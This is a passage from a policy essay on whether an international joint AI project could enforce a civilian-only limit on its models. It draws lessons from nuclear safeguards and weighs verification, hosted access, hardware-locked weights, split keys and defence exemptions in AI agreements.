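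Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the Soviet Union then supplied fuel and equipment. Sisco's briefing had warned that Washington's only strong leverage was its uranium fuel deliveries to the Tarapur power station. If Washington stopped them, India could refuse to pay the $88 million it owed for fuel and a construction loan. Neither Canada nor the United States could take back what it had already delivered, and CIRUS ran until 2010.

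### Tighter rules for suppliers

A month after the test, US Secretary of State Henry Kissinger admitted to Canada's foreign minister that American safeguards had been "lousy" too, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The United States then brought together seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union and France, in what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

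*Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025) describes the guidelines that supplier countries drew up in 1975. A buyer's government had to promise not to use imports for any nuclear explosion, even one meant for digging a canal. It also had to accept international inspection of the imported items, protect them physically and give assurances about transferring them to others.

France refused to require buyers to open all their nuclear sites to inspection, including those they had built themselves. The Nuclear Suppliers Group stopped meeting in 1978 and resumed only in 1991, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. It then required buyers to open all their sites, but years later made an exception for India. Inspectors' conclusions about India still cover only listed material and facilities, as Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in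 2024* shows.

### How inspectors notice missing plutonium

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, audits nuclear material. A government declares what material it has and where, and reports what arrives and leaves. Inspectors then compare the declarations with the material itself.

The method depends on the material's form, according to the IAEA's safeguards glossary. At most reactors, the fuel consists of separate items, which inspectors count, check for identity and measure without breaking open. At a plant that handles powders or liquids, they measure both the stock and the flow. Seals and remote monitoring help cover the time between visits.

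For each accounting period, usually a year, they calculate:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 300 kg, ships 290 kg and ends with 507 kg. Three kilograms are unaccounted for. Someone may have diverted them to make a bomb, but they may also be stuck in pipes and filters, or the gap may come from small weighing errors. If a plant processes 800 kg a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the error is 8 kg.

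Eight kilograms is also the IAEA's "significant quantity" of plutonium, roughly the amount from which a country might make a first bomb, allowing for manufacturing losses. The agency aims to detect the loss of that much separated plutonium within one month, and of plutonium in used fuel within three. These periods reflect how long a country would need to turn the material into bomb parts. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, argues that the quantity should be about one-eighth as large. Firstpost's *US was wary of India's nuclear programme even in 1960s* reports an estimate that India could produce up to 12 kg of plutonium a year. At that rate, India would have needed eight months to produce the IAEA's quantity and about one month to produce the smaller quantity.

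The standard agreement commits inspectors to detecting diversion to nuclear explosives "or for purposes unknown", so they can report an unexplained loss without finding out what happened to the material. The agreement also allows some military use. For example, a country may withdraw material from inspection to fuel a submarine if it arranges this with the agency.

Accounting can miss material that a government never declared. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts how an opposition group revealed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002. The IAEA also can't punish anyone. It reports to the United Nations Security Council, whose members may disagree about what to do.

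### Why the method fails for weights

| What inspectors rely on | Plutonium | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| A limited stock | Reactor operations limit how much can exist | Anyone with one copy can make more |
| A visible loss | Diverted material is missing from the store | The original stays in place |
| Time to react | A bomb takes further work | A copy is ready to run |
| Physical traces | Radiation and heavy containers | An ordinary storage drive |
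| A distinct forbidden product | Bomb parts differ from reactor fuel | Civilian and military requests use the same calculations |

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes and fits on a drive that someone could carry in a pocket. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, copying it takes

(2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits) ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 1,600 seconds,

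or about 27 minutes. An inspector who arrived the next morning would find the original file exactly where the government had declared it. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from the file, could confirm that nobody had altered it, but would not reveal whether another copy existed.

Nuclear inspectors can do much of their work without entering a weapons laboratory, because diverted material is missing from the civilian plant. Copying a model's weights removes nothing from the civilian data centre, so it may leave no evidence there. The extra copy is on the defence ministry's classified network, which the ministry will not let foreign inspectors search. Even if inspectors could examine the chips there, they would see the same kinds of calculation that a hospital's chips perform.

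Two differences make the comparison less discouraging. Plutonium remains usable for thousands of years, whereas a copied model falls behind as soon as the project releases a better one. A copied model also needs chips to run, and these are expensive, come from few manufacturers and are easier to count than files.

### What could replace material accounting

A project could register every authorised copy and treat any copy outside a registered machine as a breach, whatever its owner used it for. This would borrow the idea behind "purposes unknown", since an inspector who found an unregistered copy would not have to prove that an army had used it. The project might also make tiny changes to each member's weights so that a leaked copy could be traced to its source. Both measures would depend on somebody finding the copy, and tracing would also fail if later training erased the changes.

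Preventing unregistered copies would require keeping the weights in one place. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends security strong enough to keep weights from leaving a data centre, combined with close monitoring of the centre. Counting copies would then be useful again. Such security and monitoring would be hardest to achieve in a data centre on the suspected member's territory, because that member's government controls the building and the guards.

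Hardware could make copied model weights less useful. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of verification, one of which uses security features in chips. These chips could log traces of their activity for confidential analysis, and a project could encrypt its weights so that only approved chips can run them. The paper rates this layer highest for transparency but warns that owners may have to replace insecure chips.

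Logs of requests come closest to showing what people use a model for, but they would also contain patients' records and cabinet papers, which governments would hesitate to show to foreigners. Wasil and colleagues note that the US rejected a proposed inspection scheme for biological weapons partly to protect companies' secrets. One possible solution is an AI system, trusted by all the members, that would read the logs and report only whether it had found a breach. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses similar AI-assisted checks but says they depend on further progress in the technology.

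### Checking training and checking use

Researchers have made more progress on verifying how much computing a country does than on verifying what that computing is for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks for inspectors: confirming that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, confirming that the models had the required properties, accounting for all the computing at known data centres, and looking for hidden data centres.

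For the first task, inspectors might rerun a sample of logged requests on a trusted computer and compare the answers. A match would show that the log was accurate for that sample, but not whether the health ministry had passed the answers on to the army.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes one of the strictest systems. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². Governments would track AI chips from the factory, and inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. Nobody could keep more computing power outside a monitored site than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025.

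Even this system would miss a military conversion as small as EdgeRunner's. Fine-tuning a large model on that much text takes about 6.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP, about one-fifteenth of the monitoring threshold, and the eight chips needed are within the limit of 16. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to prevent superintelligence while leaving existing AI in use, so this is a gap only if someone tries to use the agreement to enforce a civilian-only limit. Their inspectors would first need to tell whether chips were training a new model or running an old one, and the agreement allows a headquarters to run an old one.

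*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes monitoring of use as difficult because inspectors would have to know about and watch every running copy of a model. A single copy on a classified network would defeat their monitoring. The paper also recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes. These have strong precedents, and the paper predicts they would work for checking many kinds of claim about AI.

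### The case for imperfect checks

Nuclear safeguards also fall short of certainty. Their stated aim includes deterring governments through "the risk of early detection", and a moderate risk adds up. If a secret breach had a 10% chance of coming to light each year, the chance over five years would be

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A government that could lose its place in the project might find that risk too high, even if it expected to get away with the breach in any given year.

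Checks on chips could also keep secret use small. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. They could serve a planning staff, but not the 1.5 million people who use GenAI.mil. To supply a whole defence ministry, a government would need a large data centre. India kept its test secret partly because very few people knew about it, and Abraham and Ramana report that the planners avoided putting decisions on paper. A government could not keep an army-wide chatbot secret that way, because thousands of employees would know which model they were using.

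Partial checks would also give the members evidence they agree on. Canada and the United States had only a disputed word and incomplete figures. An unregistered copy of a model on a military server would be hard to explain away.

The Canadian letter gave Canada a right to ask for audits that could not have shown what it most needed to know. A weak inspection scheme for AI could give members the same false comfort. A military might also gain the most from a small secret team that used the model for intelligence or targeting. Members can therefore expect partial verification to reduce military use, but it is a poor reason for the project to hand over weights it would otherwise have kept.

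The penalty for a violation matters as much as the chance of being caught. India lost its Canadian supplier but found a Soviet one. A member expelled from a joint project might likewise find another source of models.

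## Joint AI project proposals and the forms of access they could offer

Proposals for joint AI projects take different positions on military use. Brundage defines his "CERN for AI" as civilian. The research group Forethought has drafted a treaty for another project, and nothing in it would stop members' armed forces from using the models. Seven European governments launched a joint laboratory in December 2026, and the announcement stressed sovereignty.

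### What the designs say about military use

The last step of Brundage's plan is to distribute "distilled versions" of the project's most capable AI around the world. An army that got the weights of such a model could fine-tune it like any other, so the project would control only the original.

Brundage also wants security strong enough that nobody could take the weights out of a data centre without many people noticing. He suggests that if the US government took part, the National Security Agency (NSA) might regularly test the project's defences. A civilian project would then rely on a military agency to find its weak points. Brundage is wary of "capture by the national security state", but sees no better way to secure the project than involving governments closely.

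Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is an unfinished research note, and its author expects many of the details to be wrong. AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founding members: the US, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, and four countries important to chip supply (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval.

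The draft treaty has no clause against military use. The project's stated purpose is to build "safe, secure and beneficial AGI". The accompanying proposal adds the aim of "preventing destructive or destabilising applications of AI technology", but does not list them. Forethought hopes that a large lead would let the project hold back militarily valuable uses and ban some especially dangerous ones. Countries in good standing would also receive commitments that nobody will use the project's AI "to violate any country's national sovereignty" or to persecute people at home. An army could respect all of this while using the model for logistics, intelligence and air defence. The sovereignty commitment is close to the reading of "peaceful" as non-aggressive that ESA's members came to accept.

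The voting rules would give the US most of the control over military use. The US would hold 52% of the equity, the other founders would share 15%, countries in good standing would get 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23%. Ordinary questions would need only a simple majority, so the US could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. Forethought doesn't list admitting a defence ministry as a customer for an existing model among these, so the US could probably approve that alone too.

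Even the two-thirds rule might not restrain the US. Companies may buy equity but can't vote. If they bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the equity would carry votes, and the US share would be

52 ÷ 77 ≈ 67.5%,

which is just over two-thirds. Forethought's summary adds a second condition, that two-thirds of the founding members must also agree, but the draft treaty leaves it out. Enforcement is a major decision too, so the US could always block action against itself.

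In *Four institutions for governing and developing frontier AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield prefers a US-led partnership of allied governments and companies to a joint US-China project, and argues that the partnership could be more peaceful than development led by big technology companies or single states. An alliance is easier to set up than a joint US-China project, but it has less use for a civilian-only limit because allied armies already plan and train together and have little reason to fear one another's AI. The limit would mainly reassure countries outside the alliance, which would have no right to check compliance.

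A ban on members' military use of the shared model makes more sense if rivals belong to the same project. Forethought would encourage China to join, and leaves Taiwan out of the founding group partly for that reason. But members would gain the right to buy frontier chips. A Chinese member could keep the shared model away from the PLA and still give it the chips, since a limit on the model does not cover chips.

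### The European Future AI Initiative

On 2 December 2026 Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. It will pool public computing capacity and private investment to create a research laboratory, according to the French presidency's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026). Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) reports that the laboratory will be non-profit and that private partners have committed €800 million over five years. According to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*, the laboratory will have more than €1 billion in initial funding and should start work in the second quarter of 2027. The founders want to depend less on American and Chinese suppliers.

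Armed forces have as much reason as anyone to avoid foreign suppliers, so they will probably take an interest in a laboratory built for sovereignty. Neutral members helped keep ESA cautious about defence for decades, but all seven governments behind EFAI belong to NATO. The Commission also acts for neutral countries such as Austria and Ireland, but these countries are not among the founders.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, had campaigned for a European laboratory of this kind. CFG's *Building CERN for AI* presents it as a place to build AI systems that people can trust. CFG's *CERN for AI* adds that it could "improve security against external threats" and make Europe more autonomous. The phrase suggests some connection to defence, but it doesn't commit the laboratory to military work, because those threats could include cyberattacks or a supplier cutting off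 service.

EFAI also resembles the Frontier AI initiative that France, Germany and the Commission were planning earlier in the year. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* that the planners wanted to do research too early for the market and help staff start companies from it. Their priorities included AI agents and "physical AI", which covers robots, and armies want both. A spin-off using the laboratory's research could sell to a defence ministry even if the laboratory refused such work, unless the laboratory's licence forbade it.

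The most obvious source of public computing time is EuroHPC, the joint body through which the EU and participating countries run supercomputers. Its guidance for users of its AI Factories, which combine supercomputers with support services, neither permits nor excludes defence work. One of its calls is open to "public authorities", which could include a defence ministry, though each call sets its own conditions. Computing time is free, but users generally promise to acknowledge it in their publications, help with public events and submit a report afterwards, which a ministry would struggle to do for a secret project.

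EU institutions have become more willing to connect public AI spending with defence. Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, began in 2021 with a rule that most of its research must focus exclusively on civil applications. A later text from the European Parliament (2025) describes using EU funds for dual-use and defence-related technology as a step towards defence readiness. In December 2025 Parliament also gave its opinion, which was not the final law, on new rules for EuroHPC. The European Parliament's *European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC)* (2025) names defence, biotechnology and climate research among the sectors that need a lot of computing. Parliament also wants EuroHPC to promote technologies that serve "security use needs". The amendment that EuroHPC JU (2026) announced in January adds AI Gigafactories, which are much larger computing centres, to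 its mandate.

AI Factory France, a European facility that aims to promote AI in research, innovation and public services, already has a defence partner. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, lists the French armed forces ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, as a member of the consortium behind the facility. This shows that European officials see no need to keep civilian and military AI separate, but it doesn't mean that the armed forces will use EFAI's models, or even that EFAI will use the French site.

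### Five ways to give members access

A project can enforce its rules on military use only to the extent that it keeps control over the model. It could publish the weights, give them only to governments, host the model itself, lock copies to approved hardware, or split the keys to an encrypted copy among its members.

| Form of access | What a defence ministry could do | What the project would see | What the project could withhold | What members would lose |
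|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Anything, in secret | Nothing after the download | Future models | Their lead over everyone else |
| Weights for governments only | Anything, in secret | Little without inspections | Future models | Money spent on guarding copies |
| Hosted access | Unclassified work, and training on saved answers | Accounts and requests | The service, at once | Privacy and independence |
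| Weights locked to approved hardware | Secret work on approved machines | Which machines hold a licence | The next licence | Freedom to alter the model |
| Keys split among members | Whatever the unlocked copy allows | Each request to unlock | The unlocking, if enough members refuse | Speed and freedom to act alone |

The EU is already paying for a model of the first kind. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils plan for multilingual AI dominance through open-source innovation* reports that the Commission has chosen a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source model with more than 400 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would take up about 400 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of a single server with eight Nvidia H100 chips. Once Domyn publishes the weights, any army can run them on a server of that size. The model itself would give no army an advantage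 over another, since all would have it. That is somewhat reassuring for anyone worried about an arms race, but it also means that members would lose the lead they had paid for.

If the project gives the weights only to governments, members' armies can do just as much with them, though armies outside the project would have to steal a copy. Each extra copy makes theft easier. Suppose that nine governments hold one each and that every copy has a 2% chance of leaking in a given year. The chance that at least one leaks is then

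1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17%.

The project could withhold the next model from a member that broke the rules, but this threat may be a weak deterrent if the next release is a year away.

### Hosted access and military secrets

Armies avoid sending secrets to computers that somebody else controls. French forces are running Mistral's models on France's own infrastructure, EdgeRunner built its model to run on soldiers' own machines, and PLA Unit 96941 considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. A defence ministry would be even more reluctant to use a server run by foreigners, because its questions alone could reveal its plans.

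This reluctance would help the project enforce its civilian-only limits. If members could reach the model only through a foreign server, their armies would keep most classified planning and intelligence off it, even without inspections. They could still use it for unclassified paperwork, which makes up most military work, or copy some of its skills by training a smaller model on its answers.

The protection would be uneven, however, because a server is foreign to every member except its host. Forethought proposes putting half of the project's computers in the US and hiring one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI. The US government could ask one of these companies to set up a separate service for its armed forces, an option New Zealand's defence ministry would not have.

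Engineers are working on chips that keep a user's data encrypted so that even the server's owner can't read it. If these chips were reliable, an army might be willing to send its secrets to a server abroad. The project then couldn't read the army's requests and would lose its best way to notice military use. Hospitals would want the same technology to protect patient records, so the project couldn't easily refuse to offer it.

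Hosted access would also require civilian members' ministries to send citizens' data to another country and depend on a service that the project could cut off during a dispute. A government might reasonably ask that the members vote before anyone closes its accounts, but this would slow the project's strongest response to a breach.

### Weights locked to approved hardware

A project could let members run the model in their own buildings without giving them a usable copy of the weights. It would encrypt the weights and send them to an approved machine. The machine's chips would then send the project a signed message identifying themselves and the software they were running. If the project approved, it would return a key that worked for a limited time. The chips would use it to decrypt the weights in protected memory that the machine's owner could not read.

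Running the model on a licensed local machine is more attractive to a defence ministry than using a foreign server, because the ministry's questions would stay in the building. The project would know which machines had licences but not what people asked the model. It could refuse to license machines on military sites, but a ministry could connect its staff to a licensed machine elsewhere.

The project mainly gains the power to end access. If it expelled a member at a random moment, the member would have an average of 15 days of use left under a 30-day licence, whereas it could keep using ordinary weights indefinitely. But a general who planned to rely on the model in a war would worry about this power, and the Pentagon treated even a suspicion that Anthropic might switch off Claude as a security threat. The ministry would probably demand a permanent licence or use something else, in which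 case the civilian-only limit would have worked.

When Brundage wrote, he judged that the protected parts of chips were too small to hold a full-sized neural network, and he thought governments would need to press chipmakers to make better protection standard. He also noted that only small data centres were secure at the time. A government that has the chips in its own building can also spend years trying to break their protection, with better laboratories than an ordinary thief has.

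### Keys split among members

Forethought proposes encrypting the model's weights and giving each founding member a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless two-thirds of the founders agreed. With nine founders, that means six. This is meant as a safeguard against the US, which might otherwise take over the data centres on its territory once the project had built AGI.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for splitting a key in this way in 1979. Suppose that three members share a key, the number 7, and that any two of them should be able to recover it. The project picks a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as

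y = 7 + 3x,

and gives each member one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Two members can draw the line through their points and see where it crosses the axis. One member can't, because lines through a single point cross the axis at every possible height. To require six members out of nine, the project would replace the line with a curve that includes powers of x up to x⁵. Six points determine such a curve and five do not. Real systems use very large whole numbers and a form of arithmetic in which they wrap around, like hours on a clock.

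If each founder held one share, any four could stop the others from unlocking the model for an army. This would give small members far more power than Forethought's voting rules do. But six of the other founders could unlock the model without the US, which would have paid for more than half of the project. The US might insist on holding a share that was always required to unlock the model, which would give it a veto.

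A split key controls when the weights can be decrypted but not what happens to them afterward. Hospitals need the model all day, so the servers must keep a decrypted copy in memory, and the government that controls the building could try to take it. Key splitting is better suited to rare decisions, such as whether to install the model at a new site. For daily use, the project could combine it with locked hardware.

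Forethought also proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centres. These might deter the US from seizing the project, but they are far too drastic for a dispute over military paperwork, because using one would also cut off hospitals in every member country.

### How much a joint model would add for an army

The effect of withholding a model depends on what the army can get elsewhere. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, estimated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that on 3 December the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. That model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. A joint model's lead over the free alternatives is therefore roughly

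lead = open-weight gap − the joint project's own gap,

with both gaps measured from the best closed models. A joint model that matched the best closed models would give an army a lead of three months, or six if the army refused to use Chinese models. If the project was itself four months behind, the army would do better to download Kimi.

Raschka used general benchmark scores, and the gap may be larger in military subjects. In the WARBENCH tests of combat decisions, large open-weight models did clearly worse than closed ones in urban scenarios. The value of a lead also depends on the task. A three-month lead makes no difference to payroll, but in cyber operations it might let an army find flaws in an opponent's software before the opponent has a model good enough to find and fix them.

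Many militaries would be too slow to benefit from a three-month lead. A Pentagon agency took 18 months to vet Anthropic before the company could support classified projects. But once a military has approved a supplier and built a routine for installing new versions, it can stay ahead for as long as the supplier does. A joint project that supplied a military continuously would therefore help it more than a single stolen or leaked model.

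EFAI will probably not have a large lead to protect, at least in its early years. Its private commitments come to €160 million a year, while a leading model costs hundreds of millions to build from scratch. It will also have public computing time, but Parliament's text on EuroHPC acknowledges that the most advanced AI Factories, with up to 25,000 processors, are suitable only for "middle-range AI models". An AI Gigafactory would have more than 100,000 processors. If each sustained 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP, the size at which Forethought's members would need permission, would take

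10²⁷ ÷ (10⁵ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about 290 days. Newer processors would be faster, but EFAI would have to share such a centre with other users.

European armies might still want EFAI's model even if it were somewhat worse than Kimi. They would know who had trained it and on what data, and no foreign government could stop them from getting the next version. France's armed forces chose Mistral, presumably for reasons beyond its test scores.

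Forethought's project would have a much bigger lead. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than anyone would otherwise attempt, and its members would stop competing with it. Countries that kept training frontier models without permission would lose their AI trade with the members. If the plan worked, open-weight models would fall well behind, and the project would be the only source of frontier AI for its members' armies. A civilian-only limit would then require those members to defend themselves with older AI, while a country outside the project might still be building its own frontier models. Few governments would agree to that unless their main rivals had joined too. Members would accept the limit far more readily for a mediocre model, because their armies would lose little by not using it.

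### Defence exemptions in AI agreements

Governments have usually left defence out of their AI rules. The EU's AI Act of 2024 does not apply to AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Its preamble extends this exemption to systems sold for civilian use that an army later adopts, with or without changes. If a joint project supplied a model to a hospital and the defence ministry took a copy, the Act's duties to keep records and manage risks could apply to the hospital's system but not to the ministry's.

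The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, opened a binding convention on AI for signature in the same year. Article 3 excludes "matters relating to national defence" from the convention's scope. The United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025 and limited it to the non-military domain.

Independent experts sometimes exclude military AI too. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026) leaves it out, although it describes the subject as important and urgent. The paper covers many other subjects, but a government seeking advice on keeping a shared European model in civilian hands would have to look elsewhere.

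States discuss military AI at a separate series of summits. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration of principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons. The United States and China did not sign. About 60 countries had endorsed the declaration at the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024.

Some of these exemptions have legal explanations. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, so the AI Act could not have gone much further. Diplomats may also have left out defence to get agreement on everything else. But a civilian-only limit would require much more of governments than these texts did, because it would be aimed specifically at their armies, which they have so far kept exempt from general AI rules. The founders of a joint project should expect defence ministries to ask for an exemption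 during the negotiations, before any model exists.

### Alternatives to a civilian-only limit

A project could let defence ministries use its models but ban certain uses. States accepted this approach in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets them make toxic chemicals for industry, medicine and protection against chemical attack, as long as the types and amounts fit those purposes, but bans their use as weapons. In November 2024, the presidents of the United States and China affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. A joint AI project could make that a condition of membership, and either country would give up little by agreeing to it.

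The project would have the most trouble enforcing bans on uses that armies want and can hide, such as intelligence analysis directed at another member. Breaches of Forethought's commitment on sovereignty would be easier to detect because it concerns what a state does to other states, and other members would notice an invasion without examining any computer. They might have trouble proving that the invader had used the shared model, so the treaty would work better if any unlawful attack were grounds for expulsion. That rule would still not restrict military preparations in peacetime.

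Another possibility is to limit only the project's own work, as CERN does. EFAI could refuse military contracts, publish its funders and partners, and put a matching condition in the licences of companies founded by its researchers. Outsiders could check most of this from public documents. Researchers who dislike military work might also be more willing to join, and the 2018 protests at Google suggest that there are many of them. Members' armies could still use whatever the laboratory released. The founders should say so, or the public may take "civilian laboratory" to mean that no soldier will use its models.

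The members could also decide to include defence. Defence ministries could then contribute money, and the project would openly agree terms with them instead of trying to detect forbidden military use. It could, for instance, give them a separate service and require them to report serious accidents. This may be the most honest choice for close allies, particularly if they built the project to avoid depending on foreign suppliers. But a rival such as China, and perhaps neutral countries, would find membership very hard to accept. Including defence would also give up Brundage's hope that countries could spend less on matching one another's military AI.

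Including defence also creates a physical danger. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if an army's use of it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A data centre that helped to select targets could meet that test, even if hospitals depended on the same machines. An attacker would have to weigh the expected harm to civilians, but the hospitals would be safer if the project ran its military service on separate chips in a separate building.
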